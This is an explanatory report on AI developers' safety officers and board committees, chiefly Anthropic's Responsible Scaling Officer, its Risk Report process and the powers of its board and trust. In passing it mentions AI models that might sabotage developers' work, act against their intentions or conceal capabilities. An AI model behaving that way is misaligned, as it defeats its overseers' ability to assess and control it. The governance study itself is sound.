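# Named safety officers and board safety committees at AI developers

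## What are named safety roles, and what problem do they address?

A named safety role is a post or committee that an AI developer makes accountable for decisions about severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on its board of directors. Both are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and both have a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses severe risks and decides whether to go ahead. The roles address a problem that large organisations had long before AI, where many people take part in a decision and afterwards nobody can say who is accountable for it.

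### One decision, many checkers

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026), in-house experts assess the risks of the company's models and draft a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Other staff, and usually some outsiders, comment on the draft. The report and comments then go to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or release plans that rest on it may proceed. The board usually hears of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees that can elect a majority of the board.

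Suppose the evaluators ran short of time on one biology test and said so in an appendix, expecting the safety team to weigh the gap. The safety team has forty other results to read and assumes the evaluators would have flagged the gap more prominently if it mattered. The executives see a report that many reviewers have commented on, and they take the lack of complaints about biology for agreement. The board receives a decision that two senior people have already signed. Nobody has looked hard at the biology test, because everyone has a decent reason to think somebody else did.

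Commercial pressure makes that assumption more tempting. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) imagines a safety team that wants to delay a launch for more testing, although the company has already promised delivery to customers and reserved the computing capacity. Sales staff want the release, and the finance chief expects a shortfall for the quarter.

Sometimes people assume that someone else has handled a safety question because a colleague tells them so. In *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports on Mira Murati's sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before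 release. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. An officer who trusted such an assurance could have let the model skip the review in good faith.

### The problem of many hands

In such cases, it is hard to find someone to hold responsible, a difficulty political theorists call the problem of many hands. Dennis Thompson described it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson argued that the usual answers, looking to the hierarchy or holding the whole group responsible, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each person on whether their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

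Thompson returned to the subject decades later in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). He argued that blaming only the organisation makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all, whatever each of them did. He also rejected a common excuse among officials, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because everyone involved could use it, and then no one would be responsible. But he conceded that even when blame is shared out carefully, the individual faults behind an oil spill or a banking crisis, added together, still look small beside the damage.

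Many people contribute to a machine learning model, which can make it hard to hold any one of them responsible. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) describes the work from framing a problem to monitoring the finished model. Between those stages, a group of developers trains a model many times with different settings and keeps the version that scores best on the group's chosen measure. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists conditions that defeat accountability for AI, including the dilution of responsibility among roles, teams and levels within a single organisation.

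### Diffusion of responsibility

The problem of many hands concerns blame after something has gone wrong. Psychologists have found a related effect, diffusion of responsibility, that affects whether anyone acts beforehand.

In the classic experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom, and played them a recording of another participant having what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Among students who believed that they alone could hear it, 85% reported the emergency before the recording broke off. The share fell to 62% when students believed one other person was listening, and to 31% when they believed four others were. Darley and Latané suggested that a group shares both the pressure to act and the blame for doing nothing, and that a listener who cannot see the others can suppose one of them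 is already getting help. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked afterwards whether the victim was all right, which suggests they were not indifferent.

A bigger group also contains more people who might act, so the victim's chance of getting help has to be calculated separately. If each of *n* listeners acts with probability *P*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. With the experiment's rates, this formula gives an 85% chance of help by the end of the seizure with one listener, about 86% with two and about 84% with five. Help also came more slowly with five listeners than with one. By 45 seconds into the seizure, the victim had about an even chance of help from a lone bystander and no chance of help from a group of five.

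The comparison is based on 52 students who, unlike colleagues in a company, could not talk to one another. Still, something similar happens in offices. Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) describes three studies by Insiya Hussain, Subra Tangirala and colleagues. In the first, a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, employees were less willing to raise a problem when more of their colleagues knew about it. Experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults gave the same result, which held after the researchers controlled for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would do any good. Protecting staff who raise concerns is useful but would probably not remove the effect.

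Extra checkers can therefore improve safety less than expected. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who asked how many guards a nuclear site should have, gave three ways in which more guards could reduce security: a single error that undoes all of them, shirking by guards who rely on the others, and overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. A simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of the three. Commenting on Sagan's work in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) wrote that it is a mistake to assume guards do not affect one another's performance, and the point extends to almost any safety-critical task.

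Hospitals have tried the simplest version of the extra check, in which a second nurse verifies a medicine before a patient gets it. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports a comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two nurses and 2.98 with one, a difference so small that the researchers doubted its clinical relevance. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a completed record does not establish that the second nurse checked independently, since one nurse may just confirm what the other has said. Similarly, sign-offs on a model release do not establish that each person checked it independently.

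### Why name someone?

Thompson's remedy is to appoint particular people in advance as overseers. Their job is to watch how the organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, before it fails. If they neglect this job, it is clear whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster.

Thompson says overseers must be independent, meaning free of undue pressure, especially financial pressure. They must also know a great deal about the organisation, including bad habits that have not yet caused harm. These conditions are hard to meet together, because the people who know an organisation best have usually worked there for years and have friends there. Thompson admits the irony of addressing a problem of too many hands by adding more, but the new overseers have a precisely defined duty. He also thinks it is not enough to add that duty to existing officers' job descriptions.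 Anthropic has done roughly that. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced in 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and chief technology officer, as RSO.

Naming one person should reduce diffusion of responsibility, because someone who knows the decision is theirs is like the student in the experiments who thought nobody else could hear. This is an inference from the experiments, not a finding about AI companies. It also assumes that the named person can do something about the problem. If they can't, the company may only have chosen in advance whom to blame.

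### Responsibility, accountability and authority

Company policies often conflate responsibility, accountability and authority. Responsibility is the duty to do the work, such as running a test or drafting a Risk Report. Accountability is the duty to answer for the result, which includes explaining it and bearing the consequences if it is bad. Authority is the power to decide, especially to stop something that others want to do.

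Responsibility, authority and accountability can easily be separated. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, an official commission proposed a National Intelligence Director who would be personally responsible for coordinating American intelligence. The holder of that post, Thompson writes, never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job needed. An official in that position answers for failures they lack the means to prevent. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, by contrast, several government agencies shared the oversight of drilling, and none had overall authority. On the rig, the workers did not know at the time of the explosion who was in charge. An executive who may overrule the safety staff without having to tell anyone why has authority without accountability.

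For a company, authority is the costly one to hand over, since its holder can delay a product.

### Four kinds of role

AI developers have created safety roles at several levels of the organisation. An executive officer, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), is a staff member who carries out the safety framework day to day. This person is close to both the work and the chief executive.

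An internal advisory group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), consists of staff who review the evidence and make a recommendation. Such a group's strength is its expertise, but management can reject its advice.

A board committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), is made up of directors, who oversee management and can ordinarily replace the chief executive. But directors meet only occasionally and depend heavily on what management chooses to show them.

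An outside trust, such as Anthropic's LTBT, is even further removed from individual release decisions. It acts mainly by choosing directors, which can shape a company over years but is poorly suited to stopping an imminent release.

### Five tests of real authority

The title of a role does not show which powers come with it. Five questions help identify those powers, building on Thompson's conditions of independence and knowledge and on Sharma's advice to boards and investors.

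1. **Who appoints and removes the holder?** An officer whom the chief executive can dismiss will find it hard to refuse the chief executive.
2. **What does the holder get to see?** Raw test results and the objections of staff are worth more than a summary that management has written.
3. **Can the holder stop a decision alone?** A right to advise is weaker, and so is one vote among several. Money matters here as well: Sharma would have the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch, to find out whether using the safeguard would set off a financial crisis.
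4. **Who can override the holder, and does anyone record it?** An override is a decision by a higher person or body to proceed despite an objection, or to stop despite an approval. Sharma wants the decision-maker's name and reasons on file before the release, so that a chief executive cannot go first and explain later.
5. **What follows if someone bypasses the holder?** In an override the holder has at least had a say. In a bypass nobody asks. Sharma's answer is prompt escalation to a board committee, a plan to correct the fault, and clear consequences for whoever did it.

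### From one company's policy to law

Anthropic published the first version of its RSP in September 2023. The idea spread to other companies in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations signed at first, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined later.

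The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set beforehand. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also commits them to "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to carry out these promises. The mention of resources is welcome, given what happened to the intelligence director. But the commitments are voluntary, and the clause does not require a company to publish the name of the person responsible, let that person stop a release, or record any decision to overrule them.

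Two sets of rules introduced in 2025 rely on developers' safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, obliges signatories to supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish theirs, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. In most of them, it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. The grades measure what companies had written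 down, so a developer with a capable officer would have scored nothing if its framework didn't mention the role.

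## What can Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decide?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and chief executive ordinarily make the final decisions jointly on Risk Reports and the plans based on them. The officer also interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and helps rewrite it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and appeared to still be in force in early December. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and covers legal duties, such as those under SB 53, in separate documents, so the officer's powers rest mainly on the company's own promise.

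### The six duties

Anthropic undertakes to keep a member of staff in the post and gives that person six duties, adding that there may be others:

1. Propose updates to the RSP when it needs them.
2. Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments.
3. Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the RSP.
4. Oversee how the company carries out the RSP, including whether the work gets sufficient resources.
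5. Receive and address reports of possible breaches.
6. Make judgment calls about what the RSP means and how it applies.

Only the power to approve model decisions directly affects a launch. The officer reviews contracts, but the policy does not state that an unfavourable review blocks the deal. Overseeing the allocation of resources is also weaker than controlling a budget, the power that Thompson's intelligence director lacked.

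The RSP gives the RSO the job of interpreting its terms, and much of the policy depends on terms with no numerical definition. For example, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, and the board gets a vote when one kind of argument plays "a major role" in a decision.

The officer can also declare, without anyone else's agreement, that the public version of a Risk Report omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic must then obtain an outside review if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can each make the same declaration on their own, but the chief executive cannot veto the officer's. The policy does not specify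 who decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT. The RSO therefore helps draft the rules they apply when approving launches. In May 2026, for instance, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, explaining that the new wording better tracked the threat it had in mind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous actors, and the new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic found that its models might give such actors significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The revision may well be an improvement, since almost any good reference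 tool helps somebody significantly, but it changed a threshold that the RSO has to apply and can propose changing.

### How the role grew, and who has held it

The position dates from the first RSP, of September 2023. That version left the officer less to judge, because it relied on tests specified in advance, which the board was supposed to approve. It also set numerical requirements, such as a sixfold safety margin between the models tested and the danger level. After a year, Anthropic checked its compliance and found several lapses (Anthropic, 2026). Staff had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked standard techniques for drawing out what a model can do, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that the lapses had created minimal risk at most, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better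 way to track compliance.

With version 2, in October 2024, Anthropic expanded the officer's duties and dropped the idea that the board should approve tests beforehand. Staff now had to make a written case that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability. Anthropic collected the evidence for decision-makers in new Capability Reports and Safeguard Reports, and added internal critique and advice from outside experts. Under version 2, the officer had to judge more often whether an argument was convincing, and less often whether staff had run the right test on time. Judging an argument takes more expertise and is harder for an outsider to check afterwards. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reports that Anthropic also began recruiting a Head of Responsible Scaling at this time.

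The tests were also becoming less decisive. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version 2 threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3, which it presented as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). For future models, it dropped the lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid, and instead described the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. Decisions now rest mainly on Risk Reports. Each report must explain whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks, which is a much broader question than whether a safeguard meets a standard. Anthropic revised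 the text four more times by July.

Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish in October 2024 and presumably still holds the post, since no later appointment is publicly known. However, the RSP does not name the officer or commit Anthropic to announcing a change.

### How a Risk Report becomes a decision

The experts who draft a Risk Report must cover every model that was publicly available on a chosen coverage date. They must also cover any model used inside the company that poses significantly greater risks than earlier models, either because it might act against its developers' intentions or because it might automate research. For each threat, they estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, then assess the overall risk.

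Next, colleagues look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the drafters may revise the report in response. Anthropic will "usually" ask trusted outsiders to do the same, but it doesn't have to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also includes a review by Claude of the company's case that Claude is unlikely to sabotage its work.

The report then goes to the chief executive and the RSO, along with the internal feedback and any outside comments that have arrived. The comments matter because the finished report may not show how much its reviewers disliked the draft. Approving the assessment is a separate judgment from approving the plans, because an excellent assessment might show that a release is too dangerous, and a dangerous release might look safe if the assessment is poor.

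Once the two executives have approved the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), along with their decision and the internal feedback. Ordinarily, neither body has to agree, and Anthropic has not promised to wait for their reaction before acting, so a director who spotted a serious mistake would be asking the executives to reverse a decision they had already made.

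Anthropic makes many decisions between Risk Reports. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed, it has 30 days to publish one. Anthropic sets out a procedure of drafting, feedback, approval and notice for Risk Reports, but no equivalent for these shorter analyses. The officer therefore influences these decisions mainly through the general duty to approve. When the company starts using a risky new model internally between two reports, it must explain in the next one how it reached that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable, though the model may have been in use for months by then.

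### If the two signatories disagree

The policy gives the chief executive and the RSO the "ultimate determination" but has no rule for disagreements between them. It is most naturally read as requiring both to approve a plan, so either can stop it. The RSO's separate duty to approve model decisions supports that reading.

The officer's position is weaker in practice. The RSO is a member of staff, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also sits on the board. The RSP does not specify who appoints or removes the officer, or how long the appointment lasts. If the officer refused, the chief executive could therefore press the officer to reconsider, look for a more agreeable replacement or claim the final say, and none of these would clearly break the RSP.

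The board might not learn of the dispute either. The two signatories must send the board their decision and the internal feedback, but they need not record how each voted or why. An officer who wanted the board to know would have to put the objection in writing and send it with the report. Anthropic could remove most of the doubt by adding one sentence saying that a launch needs both approvals and that any disagreement goes to the board.

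### When the board and the trust must approve

The usual decision process changes when Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add relatively little risk given the risks that other developers' models unavoidably pose. Suppose three rival models can already give a malicious chemist dangerous help and Anthropic's new model can give slightly more. The total danger from such models is high, but Anthropic's contribution may be small, so the company might release a model it would have held back if the rival models didn't exist.

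If the overall risk is high and marginal risk is part of the justification for proceeding, Anthropic must also use the Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, discuss the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed, approval by the chief executive and the RSO is not enough. The board and the LTBT must also each explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either can block it.

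Because those two conditions differ, Anthropic could rely on the argument in part, publish the extra material, and still leave the decision with the two executives by saying the argument was not a major one. The RSO seems to be responsible for judging when a partial role becomes a major one. So the people who would lose some authority under the stricter process also have the first say on whether it applies.

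They could not easily hide a bad decision, because the board and the trust receive the report afterwards and can see how much of the reasoning depends on competitors. But the board and the trust would see only the company's own account. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from a research centre on AI governance, welcomes Risk Reports for making Anthropic more transparent but cautions that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

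### One report through the calendar

Some of the checks can come late, as a hypothetical example shows. Anthropic chooses March 1, 2027 as its coverage date. On that date, its staff are using a new model for large-scale autonomous research, so the report must cover the model. Anthropic also wants to start selling the model. It considers the model highly capable and intends to redact the public report heavily, which makes an outside review compulsory.

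| Date | What happens | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Coverage date | 21 days before the decision |
| March 2–21 | Experts finish the draft and colleagues comment on it | Before the decision |
| March 22 | The chief executive and RSO approve the report and the launch | The decision |
| March 24 | The board and LTBT receive the decision, report and feedback | 2 days after |
| March 31 | Last day to publish, and last day to send the report to the outside reviewer | 9 days after |
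| April 30 | The reviewer's public comments are due | 39 days after |

Three rules set the deadlines. Anthropic must publish the report within 30 days of the coverage date. It must also send the report to the outside reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and it asks the reviewer to comment within 30 days of receiving it. No rule requires Anthropic to delay the launch. It could start selling the model on March 25, before the reviewer had read the report, and the comments would be due 36 days later. Anthropic could still withdraw the model then, but customers would already be using it and competitors could have learned from it.

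The marginal-risk exception would involve the board and the trust before the launch, but not necessarily the outside reviewer. Directors and trustees could receive the report on March 24 and vote on March 29, and Anthropic would still have until March 31 to send it to the reviewer. Anthropic hopes that outside reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the trust begin, and it may later require this.

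Late comments can raise serious problems. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, METR found that a survey of how people used the model revealed little about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Internal feedback evidently does not always catch such faults. According to Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic's Risk Report*, the August report covered February 24 to July 15 and was due for publication by August 14. The LTBT could have requested an outside review of the August report, but The Next Web reported that it had not.

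Whether the next report needs an outside review may depend on how Anthropic reads its own policy. On November 10, 2026, the company told investors that it had met the automated-research threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A document dated one day earlier had described its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as not meeting the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic must obtain a review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, so it could argue that no review is due because the company has crossed it but no model has. The opposite reading is at least as sensible, because the policy counts an expected doubling of the pace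 of progress as meeting the threshold. The RSO would have to choose between the two readings.

### What version 3 did to the officer's position

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised that, whatever anyone else did, the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks at an acceptable level. Sarah Myers West, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, summarized the promise in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*: if Anthropic believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, it would stop building them.

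An officer who doubted a safeguard could rely on that promise without having to show that a delay was worth the lost revenue or the lost lead over competitors. A colleague who wanted to launch had to argue that the safeguard was adequate or propose that Anthropic publicly break its promise.

Version 3 of the policy leaves the officer more questions to decide than earlier versions did, with less to cite in support of an unwelcome decision. Anthropic now separates the measures it expects to take whatever others do from a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to adopting the second set alone. An officer who objects to a launch can now legitimately be told that a competitor will release something similar within weeks.

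Anthropic's defence is that safety is a collective action problem, in which each company's restraint helps only if others show it too. Society faces the combined risk from every developer's models. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

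Anthropic still makes some conditional promises, two of which can require a delay. The first applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety case. Anthropic must match or exceed their overall standard before proceeding. A third promise, to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is comparable, does not necessarily require a delay.

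None of these covers a close competitor with poor safeguards, which is the case the collective action argument is about. Keeping the old promise would have hurt Anthropic most in that case, so an officer would have needed the promise most then. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Critics reply that Anthropic is partly responsible for the race it cites. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement whose signatories accuse the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the documents for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing to mean that self-improving AI is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic believes the business will lose to its rivals without it. The objection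 has some force, because a company that treats the race as outside its control while helping to speed it up can always use the race as an excuse. But a pause by Anthropic alone would not necessarily make the world safer, since that depends on how many others could take its place and how careful they would be.

GovAI, by contrast, narrowly favored the change because it thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not keep. It also worried that other developers would treat the change as permission to weaken their own policies. Both points are reasonable, but GovAI was judging the policy as a whole. Even a promise that Anthropic might have broken was useful to the officer, because breaking it would have been embarrassing.

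Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in circumstances the policy does not mention. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues for slowing AI development but calls halting it altogether infeasible and undesirable. An officer needs little support from a written policy when the chief executive already wants to slow down, so the old promise would have mattered more under a chief executive who did not want to.

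### A co-founder as gatekeeper

The most common doubts about the role concern the person who holds it. Kaplan is also the chief science officer, so his reputation depends on producing impressive models, and he has to decide whether those same models are safe enough to release. As a co-founder, he presumably stands to gain a great deal of money if they sell. According to Anthropic's *S-1*, the filing for its stock-market listing, a company formed by Kaplan and the other six co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters after the listing.

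Amodei is also one of the seven founders, so ordinarily both approvals come from the same small group, who built the company together and will control most of its shareholder votes. The second approval guards against one person's carelessness or bad temper, but it does much less to guard against a belief the founders share, such as that the world is safer with Anthropic leading AI development.

Anthropic is stricter with its outside reviewers than with its Responsible Scaling Officer. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither may the people working on the review or anyone above them in the organisation. The reviewers should also not depend on Anthropic and similar companies for all their revenue and success. A co-founder would almost certainly fail the rule against financial interests, yet if such an interest can distort a reviewer's comments on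 a Risk Report, it can also affect the decision to approve one.

One argument for appointing an insider is that the job requires technical knowledge. Since version 2, the officer has had to assess complicated arguments, for example about whether a model is concealing what it can do. Someone who directs research is more likely than a lawyer or a former regulator to notice that an experiment could not have detected the problem it was designed to find. Another argument is that an insider has more standing to refuse a launch, which can mean opposing the chief executive, the sales staff and the investors in the same week. A compliance officer hired from outside would probably owe the job to the chief executive, while forcing out a co-founder for blocking an unsafe model would be a public scandal. Even the founders' votes are an advantage here, because they give Kaplan a position that does not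 depend entirely on Amodei's goodwill.

There is also some evidence that insiders have let unflattering material through. Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind after the one in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he writes that Anthropic disclosed a lot that it had no obligation to, some of it alarming. This is reassuring about the executives' candour, but it is weaker evidence of their willingness to refuse a launch, since giving up a product is a much bigger sacrifice than publishing an embarrassing fact.

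The argument from knowledge and standing is a good reason to give a senior insider the power to say no, but not to leave final approval to insiders. Thompson wanted overseers who were both independent and well informed, a combination that is rare in one person but that two people might provide together. Anthropic already has such an arrangement for marginal risk, where the executives supply the knowledge and the LTBT, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, must agree. Extending that requirement to the first release of any highly capable model would probably delay the release by weeks, but someone with nothing to gain from the launch would have to approve it.

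## Who can overrule Anthropic's management on safety?

Anthropic's board can overrule the chief executive, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can replace most of the board. The company's seven co-founders and its employees, if they vote together, can apparently overrule the trust. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) made many of these details public on October 26, 2026. The company filed two other documents with it, a proposed charter and the agreement that governs the trust. Parts of this structure take effect only when the planned stock-market listing goes ahead.

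### The safety and risk committee

The board's safety and risk committee has two members. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, identifies them as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. When Narasimhan joined the board in April 2026, Anthropic pointed to his work overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. That experience is relevant, but a drug company needs an outside regulator's approval before it can sell a product, while Anthropic's executives ordinarily approve their own releases.

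Sharma says the committee helps oversee the safety and security of models, but he mentions no power to block a release. Before each release, a staff group called the Frontier Red Team examines whether the model could help cyberattackers, and the company decides case by case whether to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it. The RSP leaves such decisions to the chief executive and the RSO, so unless the board has given the committee more power, Narasimhan and Liddell would need to persuade other directors in order to stop a launch. They could still usefully question the RSO in more detail than a full board meeting allows, though there is a limit to how much two people can read, especially when one of them runs Novartis.

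### Seven seats on the board

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, lists who held the board's seven seats in early October. Common shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Holders of preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected Narasimhan, Liddell and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and left its fourth seat empty. The charter then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie.

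The board's empty seat could determine the outcome of a safety dispute. If the Amodeis and Razavi backed a launch and the trust's three directors opposed it, the vote would be three to three, and Dario Amodei would break the tie on a launch he had backed. A fourth trust director who also opposed the launch would block it by four votes to three. The trust can fill the seat, but until it does, its directors would also need Razavi's vote to block a launch the Amodeis support. The charter proposed for the listing may not keep the tie-break.

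Sharma also notes that the proposed charter attaches extra approval requirements to one of the trust's seats. On a seven-member board, the trust needs four directors for a majority, so anyone able to withhold that approval could limit it to three, at least for a while.

Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on its nominating and governance committee, which Nasdaq would normally require to be independent of management. KSL reports that Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" and that Anthropic counts as one because the trust controls most of the board. An executive may therefore sit on the committee because of the trust, which exists partly to check management.

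### The trustees and their powers

Four of the trust's five seats were filled in late October, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, is also a trustee. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined in the summer of 2026, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on defence and technology, joined in October.

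Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that keep them free of any financial interest in the company, so that they can balance the public's interests with those of stockholders.

The trustees' independence could be compromised, however, because they can leave the trust for jobs at Anthropic. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, did so in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, leaving the fifth seat vacant. This does not show that he was lenient with the company as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to avoid quarrels with the people who would hire them. A waiting period of a year or two between the posts would weaken that incentive.

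The trustees' knowledge of AI safety is a bigger concern. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among their fields of expertise, ahead of national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four current trustees cover the other fields well, but none of them became known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not like an AI safety body. That seems right for now, though the trustees could easily change it by filling the vacancy with an AI safety expert.

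The trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of the directors, which it does through a special share, Class T. Trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. However, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can stop company decisions. It clearly can under the marginal-risk exception, which requires its approval. In other cases it has to work through the directors.

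Version 3.2 of the RSP also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and entitled it to regular briefings. These powers partly solve the knowledge problem, because an economist and an astrophysicist can ask specialists to look for faults in the company's argument, and management cannot choose a lenient reviewer without the trust's consent. But the trust has to request a review, which it did not do in August 2026, and a launch does not have to wait for the result.

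### The founders' share

Immediately before the listing, Anthropic will issue a single Class F share to a company that the seven co-founders own. It is one of five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
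| F | The founders' company | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors outside the trust's majority | No |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

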